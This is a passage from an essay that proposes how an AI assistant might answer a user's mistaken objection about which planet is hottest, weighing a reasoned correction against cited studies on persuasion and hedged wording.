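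The reasoned reply will probably correct the most people. It explains why the user's true observation doesn't settle the question, and it gives figures that anyone can look up. It doesn't apologise, because the assistant has made no mistake. The user may still rate the assistant lower than if it had agreed. People did this with the firm "objective" persona that Naveed and Fain tested, although that persona was also blunter.

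This third reply is a reasoned proposal, because no experiment has been found that compares these replies after a wrong factual objection. The conspiracy study is the closest, but even its shorter conversations contained nearly 600 words from the AI, about ten times as many as the reply above. Correcting a mistake about a simple fact may take fewer words, though this is a guess.

The offer to compare measurements is the least tested part. It mainly protects against the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct objection, by inviting the user to send evidence, which the models that Ma and colleagues tested could often use. It also makes the next objection more informative, since a user who is right is more likely to have a source. The offer should name specific evidence, because a general "I could be wrong" might make the correction less persuasive, as unsure wording did in the study by Wu and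 colleagues.

If the user just repeats that it must be Mercury, the assistant can briefly say that its answer is the same and move on. One good explanation may achieve most of what a longer argument would. If the user sends a table of temperatures instead, the assistant should read it before answering. If the table shows that the assistant was wrong, the assistant should say so plainly and explain what it missed.
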